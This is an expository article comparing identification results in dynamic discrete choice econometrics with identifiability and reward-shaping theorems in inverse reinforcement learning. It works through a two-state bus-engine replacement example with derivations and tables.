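# How identification results in dynamic discrete choice econometrics correspond to identifiability theorems in inverse reinforcement learning

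## The model shared by dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning

Dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning both infer what people want from the decisions they make over time. The data are sequences of situations and decisions, such as a worker accepting or declining job offers, a driver choosing turns, or a maintenance manager keeping or replacing engines. The analyst assumes that the decision maker looks ahead, and looks for payoffs that would explain the observed decisions. Dynamic discrete choice developed in econometrics in the 1980s. Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning method that dates to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The two literatures developed mostly separately and use different terms, but they arrived at nearly the same equations. Researchers in both fields have proved theorems about what choices can and cannot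 reveal, and these theorems can be compared because the model is shared.

### States, actions and the engine example

A Markov decision process describes an agent who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. In each period the agent is in a state s, picks one of finitely many actions a, and receives a reward r(s,a). The next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent discounts rewards by a factor β between 0 and 1 per period and tries to maximize their expected discounted sum. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment consists of the transition probabilities and β, but not the reward.

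The standard example in econometrics is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace each bus's engine. A replacement cost about $8,000 on average. Keeping an old engine meant higher running costs and a greater risk of a breakdown on the road, which would lose the company goodwill among its passengers. Nobody had a record of the cost of lost goodwill, so Rust tried to infer it, together with the other running costs, from Zurcher's decisions. Thirteen years before Ng and Russell (2000), he described this in a footnote as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from known costs.

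A two-state version of Zurcher's problem, with invented numbers, is small enough to work through by hand. The engine is either good (g) or worn (w), and each period the manager either keeps it (K) or replaces it (R). The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Chance that the next state is g | Chance that the next state is w | Observed probability of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
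| g | R | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| w | K | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w | R | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The analyst knows everything in the table. The four rewards r(g,K), r(g,R), r(w,K) and r(w,R) are unknown.

The textbook version of the model has no noise, so it cannot produce a table like this one. The value V(s) of being in state s satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)], and one action is best in each state unless there is an exact tie. A manager who follows this rule either always replaces the engine in a given state or never does. But the 124 replacements in Rust's records happened at anything from about 83,000 to 387,000 miles. A model that gives zero probability to choices people made has a likelihood of zero, so the analyst cannot fit it. Researchers in both fields therefore add randomness to the model, but they explain its source differently.

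### Shocks that the analyst does not see

In the econometric model, each action a carries an extra payoff ε(a) in each period, called a preference shock, which the agent sees before choosing and the analyst never sees. For example, a mechanic may be off sick, or a rebuilt engine may be ready in the shop. The agent chooses the action with the highest total of r(s,a), ε(a) and future value. The agent doesn't randomize, but the choices look random to the analyst, who can't see the shocks.

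To get a usable formula, econometricians assume that the shocks are independent across actions and periods, that they influence the next state only through the action the agent picks, and that they follow a Gumbel distribution (also known as type 1 extreme value), a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. With mean zero and scale 1, its distribution function is F(x) = exp(−exp(−x − γ)), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now, leaving out today's shock, and choosing optimally from then on:

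Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here V(s) is the expected value of arriving in s before the shocks are known, that is, the expectation of the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The Gumbel assumption makes this expectation easy, as the step-by-step proof by Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows. The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) lies below some number x is a product with one factor per action, and the exponents in that product add up to give exp(−exp(−x − γ) · Σₐ exp Q(s,a)). This is again a Gumbel distribution, moved to the right by log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The shocks have mean zero, so the shift is the expectation:

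V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

A similar integral gives the probability that action a comes out on top:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Econometricians call this rule the multinomial logit and machine learning researchers call it the softmax. Putting the definition of Q into the formula for V yields the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp[r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)]

It is the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp where the maximum used to be. The log-sum-exp is never below the maximum and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of actions, which for the engine is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Because β is below 1, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, so a reward and an environment together imply exactly one policy. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives the line from which most of the identification results in either field start:

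log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The left side is observable, and the right side contains the unknown reward. For the good engine, log π is −0.105 for keeping and −2.303 for replacing, so keeping is worth log 9 ≈ 2.20 more than replacing, including future rewards. For the worn engine, both logarithms are −0.693, so the two actions are worth the same.

### An entropy bonus

Machine learning researchers derive the same formulas by assuming that the agent randomizes on purpose. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) plus this entropy. In each state, it then chooses probabilities q(a), summing to 1, to maximize Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a). Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0,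 where η is the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. So q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax. The difference Q(s,a) − log q(a) is therefore the same for every action. It equals log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is also the maximized value. The soft Bellman equation and the other formulas follow as before.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proved this for continuous actions, with integrals in place of the sums used here, and built a training algorithm for simulated robots on the result. The paper points out that the bonus has to cover future states too. The agent with preference shocks steers towards states where it will have several good options, because it expects to see its next shocks before choosing. An agent that only randomizes its current action, as in an older method called Boltzmann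 exploration, does not, so the two models would differ if the bonus covered only the current state.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues had already derived the softmax in 2010 by starting from observed behavior instead of a model of the agent. Their method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, selects the most random policy among those that reproduce certain average totals in the expert's behavior, such as the discounted number of replacements in the engine example. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the multipliers on these matching constraints are the weights of a linear reward, and that the selected policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation for that reward.

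An unobserved payoff and a preference for randomness lead to the same formula because the entropy bonus equals the average shock that the econometrician's agent receives by choosing after it has seen the shocks. Under the Gumbel assumption, the expected shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, is −log π(a|s). This value is larger for actions the agent rarely takes, because it takes them only when their shocks are unusually large. Averaging −log π(a|s) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy, which is 0.325 per period with a good engine and 0.693 with a worn one.

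Kang states the result as an equivalence theorem. With zero-mean Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and an entropy weight of 1, both models give the same Q, policy and probability distribution over observed histories for any given reward and environment. Shocks with a nonzero mean m would add the constant βm/(1−β) to every Q without changing the policy. If the shocks had scale σ, dividing all rewards by σ would give the unit-scale model with the same policy, so setting the scale to 1 only chooses the unit of reward.

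### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem concerns behavior, and two models that predict the same behavior can explain it differently. In one, the agent always does what is best for it, and the analyst lacks information. In the other, the agent actually chooses at random. Data on states and actions cannot settle which is right. Economists tend to find the second explanation implausible. Rawat and Rust write that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, as opposed to the rewards it brings. A more favorable interpretation is that the entropy term represents a penalty for the effort of thinking. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) starts from an agent who is penalized for every departure from a default of choosing uniformly at random, and this objective equals the entropy-regularized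 one up to a constant. Rawat and Rust accept a similar account for one-off choices but add that a sequential version would have to include the agent's changing beliefs in the state, which the standard model does not do.

The disagreement affects how welfare is measured. If the shocks are real payoffs, V(s) measures the agent's welfare and includes them. In the engine example, their discounted value can be computed from the observed policy and the environment, without knowing the rewards. It is 4.81 starting from a good engine and 5.20 starting from a worn one. An analyst who treats the noise as error, or as a training device, would leave these amounts out. The interpretation can also reverse a conclusion about whether banning an action harms the agent. A ban always hurts an agent who receives the shocks as payoffs, because it removes a chance at a high draw, but banning a bad action may help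 an agent who would otherwise choose it by mistake.

The equivalence also does not cover all of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell assumed an exactly optimal expert with no noise, which leads to different theorems. The Bayesian method that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007 uses a softmax, but applies it to the Q of the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent makes noisy choices now but plans as if its future choices will have no noise. The first maximum entropy method, from 2008, matches the shared model only when transitions are deterministic. Rawat and Rust explain that, with random transitions, it also counts the environment's randomness as entropy and biases the inferred agent towards risk. Ziebart's causal entropy removed that problem.

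### What "identified" means

An analyst who has watched 100 periods with a worn engine can estimate the replacement probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. After 10,000 periods, the standard error falls to 0.005. More data reduce this estimation error, but identification is about whether only one reward would fit even if the analyst knew the policy exactly, knew the transition probabilities and β, and was right about the Gumbel shocks. Rawat and Rust describe the model as a function that turns a reward and an environment into a policy, and identification as the question of whether that function can be inverted.

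The difference between Q(s,a) and Q(s,b) in a state is identified because it equals the difference between the log probabilities of choosing a and b. The reward is not identified. The engine example has four unknown rewards but only two free probabilities, one per state, so several reward functions must fit equally well. These reward functions are observationally equivalent, and a better estimator cannot distinguish between them because non-identification, in Kang's words, "is a fact about the model".

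Identification is therefore always relative to assumptions. Econometricians usually take β as known and assume that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the true probabilities (rational expectations). They also take the shape of the shock distribution as given, although nobody observes it. Dropping any of these assumptions leaves more undetermined, and adding one, such as a known reward for one action, leaves less. A quantity computed from the reward can be identified even when the reward itself is not. For example, a prediction is identified if all the rewards that fit the data give the same prediction.

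How much of this matters depends on what the reward is for. Econometricians mostly want to predict the effects of government measures (which they call policies, a word that reinforcement learning uses for decision rules). Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data contain almost no evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and calculated that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would make most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody can check such a calculation against data before the tax changes. If two rewards fit the Danish data equally well but imply opposite effects, even a precise estimate is no use for predicting what a lower tax would do. The claim that most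 Danes would be better off requires correct payoffs as well as correct predictions of behavior.

In machine learning the reward is usually a means of training an agent. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application, Google Maps researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes that were 16–24% better. Any reward that yields good routes serves this purpose. As long as the agent works in the environment where the demonstrations took place, observationally equivalent rewards produce the same policy, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm finds. It matters when the environment changes, because those rewards may then produce different policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward was learned from city traffic and which then has to drive in the country, where other vehicles move differently.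 Its designers face the same problem as economists, although they can test the car before selling it.

### Two vocabularies

| Term used here | Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | flow utility, flow payoff | reward, or cost with the sign reversed |
| Policy π | conditional choice probability | policy |
| Softmax | multinomial logit | softmax or Boltzmann policy |
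| Q | choice-specific value | soft Q-function |
| V | expected value before the shocks, log-sum | soft value function |
| Q − V | log choice probability | soft advantage |
| Noise scale (set to 1) | scale of the Gumbel shocks | temperature, entropy weight |
| Inferring rewards | structural estimation | inverse reinforcement learning |
| Reference action | normalizing or anchor action | no settled term |
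| Use in a new environment | counterfactual | reward transfer |

### Contact between the fields

Stefano Ermon and colleagues proved in 2015, in work on the movements of herders in East Africa, that dynamic discrete choice models contain maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case. V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had shown in 1993 that one can estimate the policy directly from the data and use it to calculate values, which avoids solving the soft Bellman equation again for every candidate reward. In 2017 Mohit Sharma, Kris Kitani and Joachim Groeger based an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on this econometric method.

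Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, a team that included the same three researchers, went further in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) and compared the estimation methods themselves. Rust's 1987 method, the nested fixed point algorithm, solves the agent's problem for a trial reward, checks how likely the observed choices are, adjusts the reward and repeats. Sanghvi and colleagues showed that for rewards linear in known features, this is equivalent to Ziebart's method. Both methods raise the weight on a feature when the expert accumulates more of it than the model predicts, and stop when the totals agree. Sanghvi and colleagues present their paper as the first to make the connections among these methods explicit. That seems fair for the full set of four methods they cover, but less so for the basic link between the models, which Ermon's group had already proved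 and which they credit Sharma and his coauthors with observing.

Zeng and colleagues credit the formal equivalence to another source, a 2020 paper by Tien Mai and Patrick Jaillet. They use the equivalence to design an algorithm that alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward, without fully solving the agent's problem. In the other direction, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt brought temporal-difference learning, a core technique of reinforcement learning, into the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models, so the analyst no longer has to estimate the transition probabilities.

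Two surveys set out the correspondence at length in 2026. Kang's lecture note, from a business school, appeared in June, and an economics encyclopedia article by Rawat and Rust followed in August. Rust also wrote the bus engine paper. Some researchers were still unaware of the connection in 2024, when a paper that Rawat and Rust mention independently derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks, some four decades after econometricians began to use it in dynamic models. Earlier contact between the two fields mostly concerned algorithms and computing time, with much less attention to identification theorems.

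## How much of the reward choice data leave undetermined

An analyst who knows the policy and the environment exactly still needs one more number per state, the value of being in that state, to work out the reward. Econometricians knew this by 2002, and machine learning researchers published their own proof in 2021.

### From choice probabilities to differences in Q

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, took the first step while looking for an estimation method that needed less computing. They showed how to recover the differences between a state's Q values from its choice probabilities, a method econometricians now call the Hotz–Miller inversion. With Gumbel shocks, the difference between two Q values equals the difference between the log probabilities of the two actions.

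Other shock distributions work too, as long as the analyst knows which one applies. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues) describes the result as a one-to-one mapping between the values of the actions and the choice probabilities. Suppose the shocks in the engine example were normal, with the same variance as the Gumbel shocks. The observed 90% would then imply that keeping a good engine is worth 2.32 more than replacing it, instead of 2.20. No distribution lets the analyst recover the level of Q. Adding 100 to both Q values in a state doesn't change which action is best for any draw of the shocks, so the mapping is one-to-one only for the differences.

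A difference in Q is not yet a difference in rewards, because Q includes the future. For the good engine, the environment and the policy together imply

2.20 = r(g,K) − r(g,R) − 0.45 [V(g) − V(w)]

The last term reflects the 50% chance that a good engine the manager keeps will be worn next period, which the manager discounts by 0.9. The more a good engine is worth relative to a worn one, the larger today's payoff from keeping it must be to offset that risk and explain the same choices. The data determine the total of 2.20, but not how it splits between today's payoff and the last term.

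Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Econometrics*, showed that the solution of a stationary infinite-horizon model stays the same under a broad class of changes to the reward. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credited him with the finding that these models are generically not identified, and derived the "exact degree of underidentification". Following Hotz and Miller, they treated the Bellman equations as restrictions that tie the observed probabilities to the unknown rewards, and asked how much the restrictions leave undetermined. They answered this both for shocks that are independent over time and for a harder case in which people differ in lasting ways that the analyst does not observe. According to Kang, their result for independent shocks is that two rewards that imply the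 same policy in the same environment differ by potential shaping.

### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding theorem for an agent with an entropy bonus. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π the optimal policy and v the value function:

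r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

For a given policy π and function v, at most one reward makes π optimal with v as the value function. Under such a reward, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Replacing Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) and solving for r gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

It remains to check that the formula works for any v, however odd. Start from the reward it gives and compute Q as if v were the value function. The terms with future values cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q values is

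log Σₐ exp[log π(a|s) + v(s)] = v(s) + log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. The equation has only one bounded solution, so v is the true value function, and the softmax gives exp[Q(s,a) − v(s)] = π(a|s), as required. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness step directly, by looking at the states where the true value exceeds v by the most and by the least. The largest gap can be no more than β times itself, so it cannot be positive, and by the same reasoning the smallest gap cannot be negative.

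They also explain the result by counting. There are |S||A| unknown rewards. In each state the probabilities sum to 1, so the policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, and |S| remain undetermined. The theorem shows that these are the values v(s). One of these |S| degrees of freedom changes only the overall level of the rewards, since raising v by c in every state raises every reward by (1 − β)c. The other |S| − 1 change how the rewards compare with each other.

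For the engine, the formula gives a different reward for each choice of v(g) and v(w). Here are three of them:

| | v(g) = 0, v(w) = 0 | v(g) = 10, v(w) = 5 | v(g) = 0, v(w) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(g,K) | −0.11 | 3.14 | −2.36 |
| r(g,R) | −2.30 | −1.30 | −2.30 |
| r(w,K) | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| r(w,R) | −0.69 | −4.69 | 4.31 |

All three columns imply that the manager keeps a good engine 90% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time. The middle column looks like an ordinary maintenance problem, in which good engines earn money and replacing a worn one is expensive. In the right-hand column, running a worn engine gives a higher reward than running a good one, and the manager enjoys replacing worn engines. Rust wanted to learn how running costs rise with wear. The choices alone do not even determine whether these costs rise, so he had to assume more about the rewards to estimate them.

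The reward in the left-hand column is log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it reproduces any policy perfectly without explaining anything. Under this reward, every state has value zero because the expected reward in each period offsets the expected shock. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum entropy algorithms implicitly use much the same reward, because they model the demonstrator as ignoring the future.

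Cao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a randomly generated problem that has 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave a fitting algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted rewards implied policies within about one part in ten thousand of the true one, but the rewards were wrong. The policy has only 40 free probabilities and the problem has 50 rewards, so 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards remain undetermined even without sampling error.

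The ambiguity remains with a finite horizon if the reward may change from period to period. The same formula applies with a value v(t,s) for each period and state, and all of these values are free except the final ones, which Cao and colleagues take as known.

### The same set in econometric terms

Cao and colleagues assume the softmax, and Magnac and Thesmar only a known shock distribution. To compare the two results, drop the Gumbel assumption. V(s) is still the expectation of the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), and adding a constant to every Q value in a state still raises V(s) by that constant. The gap V(s) − Q(s,a) therefore depends only on differences in Q. The Hotz–Miller inversion recovers those from the policy, so the analyst can calculate the gap. Call it ψ(s,a). The two derivations then run in parallel:

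| Quantity | Any known shock distribution | Gumbel shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) | ψ(s,b) − ψ(s,a) | log π(a\|s) − log π(b\|s) |
| V(s) − Q(s,a) | ψ(s,a) | −log π(a\|s) |
| r(s,a) | v(s) − ψ(s,a) − β E[v(s′)\|s,a] | v(s) + log π(a\|s) − β E[v(s′)\|s,a] |
| r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a), same policy | D(s) − β E[D(s′)\|s,a] | D(s) − β E[D(s′)\|s,a] |

E[·|s,a] is the average over next states, and D = v₁ − v₂ is the difference between the two value functions. The third line in the right-hand column is Cao and colleagues' formula. Their proof also works for the left-hand column with ψ in place of −log π, provided the inversion holds and every action has positive probability.

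The last line is the same in both columns because the shock term depends only on the policy, which the two rewards share. A different shock distribution shifts the whole set of observationally equivalent rewards but doesn't change its shape. So the set that Cao and colleagues describe is the econometric set with Gumbel shocks.

Writing h for −D turns the last line into the usual form of potential shaping:

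r₁(s,a) = r₂(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

Kang proves directly that shaping doesn't change behavior. Shaping lowers every Q value in state s by the same amount h(s), and a shift shared by all actions leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the engine table, setting h(g) = −10 and h(w) = −5 turns the left-hand column into the middle one.

### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

The theorem on potential shaping comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, published a year before Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning. The paper concerned the forward problem, in which a designer already has a reward and wants to add extra rewards so that an agent learns faster. The danger is that the agent pursues the extra rewards at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding β h(s′) − h(s) to a reward r(s,a,s′), which may also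 depend on the next state s′, preserves the optimal policies for every function h and under every transition law.

The proof rests on a cancellation. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted sum of the added terms is

[β h(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β [β h(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β² [β h(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

Each later value of h appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. Every plan that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of plans does not change. The cancellation happens on each path separately, so it does not depend on how likely the paths are. Preference shocks or an entropy bonus do not affect it either, so the softmax policy is also unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. With a different discount factor, the terms would no longer cancel.

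Because of this cancellation, two plans that start in the same state lose the same h(s₀), so the choices identify the difference between their total discounted rewards. For example, a manager with a worn engine could replace it every period, starting now, or never replace it. Leaving out the shocks, the first plan's total is about 14.5 lower than the second's in all three columns of the engine table.

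However, the 1999 theorem is about agents who always pick the best action, and Cao and colleagues point out that for such agents, in a fixed environment, shaping does not generate all the rewards that share an optimal policy. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal. Softmax choices rule out both alternatives, because doubling the rewards would change the 90% and a reward of zero would imply an even split in both states. Researchers added randomness so that the model could fit the data, but it also makes the data more informative, because the choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

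### Shaping before and after averaging

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged under every transition law, whereas in the econometric literature Rawat and Rust warn that observationally equivalent rewards imply different behavior once the transitions change. The two claims are compatible because they concern adding the shaping term to different objects.

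An agent chooses before it knows the next state, so only the average of r(s,a,s′) over next states affects its choice. Cao and colleagues note that, for a fixed environment, a reward on (s,a,s′) therefore adds no generality over r(s,a). Averaging turns the shaping term into β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s), which is a fixed number for each state and action, calculated with the original probabilities p. If the probabilities change to p̃, a term attached to (s,a,s′) averages to a new number and still cancels along every path. The fixed number does not adjust. Compared with correct shaping in the new environment, it is off by

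β Σₛ′ [p(s′|s,a) − p̃(s′|s,a)] h(s′)

This error usually differs between actions, so it affects choices. Suppose better oil raises the chance that a good engine stays good from 0.5 to 0.8. The middle column of the engine table now contains an unintended bonus of 1.35 for keeping a good engine, relative to the left-hand column. The left-hand column still implies that the manager replaces worn engines 50% of the time, while the middle column now implies 79%. Data from the old environment cannot show which prediction is right, because the rewards were equivalent there.

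### Dates, assumptions and citations

Econometricians reached the result first. Rust's chapter came out 27 years before the paper by Cao and colleagues, and Magnac and Thesmar's article came out 19 years before it. The econometric result also covers more kinds of shocks. The two literatures are closer in the horizons they cover. Rust treated the stationary infinite-horizon case, Magnac and Thesmar worked with short panels and a two-period model, and Cao and colleagues cover both infinite and finite horizons. The horizon has little effect on the form of the ambiguity, because the equation behind it links one period to the next in either case.

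The reference list of the November 2021 version suggests that Cao and colleagues did not know the econometric theorems. They trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on linear control systems and then turn to economics. They quote Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that decision rules change when government policy does, and cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labor demand as an early dynamic version of the problem. But they do not cite Hotz and Miller, Rust, or Magnac and Thesmar, and they credit the observation that rewards are not identifiable to a 1998 paper by Russell, published four years after Rust's chapter. These omissions do not prove that they had never seen the econometric papers, but since they discussed related economics, they had good reason to cite the theorem closest to their own.

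"Rediscovery" therefore seems a fair word for the paper's result on the set of equivalent rewards, but not for the whole paper, which also shows how observing behavior in a second environment can narrow the set. The word also doesn't fit the 1999 shaping theorem. Rust had already shown that changes to the reward can leave behavior unchanged within one environment, but Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes leave it unchanged in every environment.

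Not all machine learning papers shared this reference list's omission. Ermon's group connected the two models in 2015. The comparison of estimation methods by Sanghvi and colleagues, which builds on Rust and on Hotz and Miller, appeared in the same year as the theorem. By 2026, Kang credited the result to Magnac and Thesmar together with Cao and colleagues, and described his own version as restating the econometric result in the language of entropy regularization.

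## Fixing the reward of a reference action and potential shaping

Choice data leave one number per state undetermined, so an analyst who wants a single reward has to add one piece of information per state. Econometricians usually pick a reference action a₀ and fix its reward in every state, most often at zero. In the engine example, the analyst could set r(g,R) and r(w,R) to zero. That leaves two unknown rewards, r(g,K) and r(w,K), and two free probabilities to determine them. Rawat and Rust call this the "exactly identified" case.

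### How one known reward per state determines the rest

The proof in Kang's lecture note, which credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar, also works as a recipe. Apply log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) to the reference action and replace Q by its definition:

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

Only V is unknown here. There is one equation per state, and the equations are linear because the log-sum-exp has dropped out. After solving them, the analyst puts V into Cao and colleagues' formula to obtain the reward of every other action:

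r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The term −log π(a₀|s) is the agent's average loss from committing to the reference action for one period before seeing the shocks. The first equation adds up these losses along the path of an agent who takes a₀ in every period. If the reference reward is zero, always taking a₀ has zero value, so V(s) is the value of being free to choose.

The recipe selects one shaping function. Take any reward r that fits the data, and suppose the analyst wants the reference action to have reward k(s) instead of r(s,a₀). The shaping function h that achieves this must satisfy

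h(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a₀) h(s′) = r(s,a₀) − k(s)

The only solution is the discounted total of r(s,a₀) − k(s) for an agent who always takes a₀. The largest difference between any two solutions is at most β times itself, so it must be zero. The value function is unique for the same reason.

A known reference reward also saves computing time. Rawat and Rust note that an analyst who uses Hotz and Miller's method with a reward built from, say, 20 known features normally solves 21 linear systems, each with one equation per state. If the reward of a reference action is known, the analyst needs to solve only one system.

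### The engine with each action as the reference

Suppose first that replacing has reward zero. A replaced engine is good in the next period, so V(g) = 2.303 + 0.9 V(g), which gives V(g) = 23.026. For a worn engine, V(w) = 0.693 + 0.9 V(g) = 21.416.

Now suppose that keeping has reward zero instead. A worn engine that the manager keeps stays worn, so V(w) = 0.693 + 0.9 V(w) = 6.931. A good engine has an even chance of wearing out, so V(g) = 0.105 + 0.45 [V(g) + V(w)] = 5.863. The second formula then supplies the remaining rewards:

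| | Replacing fixed at 0 | Keeping fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| V(g) | 23.026 | 5.863 |
| V(w) | 21.416 | 6.931 |
| r(g,K) | 2.921 | 0 |
| r(g,R) | 0 | −1.716 |
| r(w,K) | 1.448 | 0 |
| r(w,R) | 0 | 0.962 |

Both columns reproduce the observed choices, but they give different immediate payoffs when the engine is worn. On the left, the immediate payoff from keeping the engine is 1.448 higher than from replacing it. The manager is still indifferent on average because replacement leads to a good engine, which is worth more than a worn one. On the right, a worn engine is worth more than a good one, so replacing it gives up future value, and an immediate payoff of 0.962 makes up for that loss.

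The shaping function with h(g) = 17.163 and h(w) = 14.485 turns the left-hand column into the right-hand one. These values are the differences between the two V functions, and also the discounted totals that a manager who never replaces an engine would collect under the left-hand rewards.

### Is it only a normalization?

Kang describes the reference action as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". They write that if the assumed reference reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the choices perfectly, and counterfactual predictions may fail.

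Kang is right about behavior in the environment where the analyst collected the data. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of rewards for the reference action, exactly one reward function with those reference rewards reproduces the policy. The assumption therefore rules out no such policy, and data from that environment cannot contradict it. It also doesn't change the ranking of plans from a given starting state, because potential shaping preserves that ranking.

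Rawat and Rust are concerned with the recovered reward itself, and here the recipe shows how large the error is. Suppose that the true reference reward is k(s) and the analyst sets it to zero. Let W(s) be the discounted total of k for an agent who always takes a₀. The analyst's estimate is then

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) W(s′) − W(s)

If k is the same in every state, W is k/(1 − β) everywhere and each estimated reward is too low by k, so comparisons between rewards are correct. If k varies from state to state, so does W, and the estimates distort comparisons between actions that lead to different states. The term "location" is therefore slightly misleading, because only one of the |S| restrictions sets the overall level. The other |S| − 1 specify how the reference reward varies across states, and setting it to zero everywhere assumes that it doesn't vary.

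In the engine example, suppose that running a good engine costs 2.08 per period, running a worn one costs 3.55, and replacing either costs 5. An analyst who fixes the reward of replacement at zero adds 5 to every reward and so compares them all correctly. An analyst who fixes the reward of keeping at zero assumes that wear has no effect on running costs, which is the effect Rust wanted to measure. Replacing a worn engine then appears to give a higher immediate reward than keeping it, although it actually costs 1.45 more.

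*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, an earlier paper by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), takes a position in between. They call the assumption strong when the aim is to find the exact reward for use in counterfactuals, but consider an arbitrary reference action and reward justified when any reward compatible with the policy will do. It seems most useful to treat the restriction as a substantive claim in the first case and as a convention in the second.

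Fixing the reward of a reference action is probably called a normalization because of static models, where it is harmless. For example, if a commuter chooses between car, bus and bicycle, and the choice has no effect on later days, only differences between the three payoffs affect the choice. Setting the bus payoff to zero subtracts the same number from all three, which leaves these differences unchanged. The analyst loses only comparisons between situations, such as whether the commuter is better off on dry days than on wet ones. In the formulas, this is the case β = 0, where the shaping term reduces to −h(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

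When β is positive, shaping changes the difference r(s,a) − r(s,b) by

β [Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − Σₛ′ p(s′|s,b) h(s′)]

This is zero if both actions lead to the same average h, which is unusual in a dynamic problem because actions matter partly by leading to different states. For the worn engine, it equals 0.9 × (14.485 − 17.163) = −2.410, which turns the advantage of keeping the engine from 1.448 into a disadvantage of 0.962.

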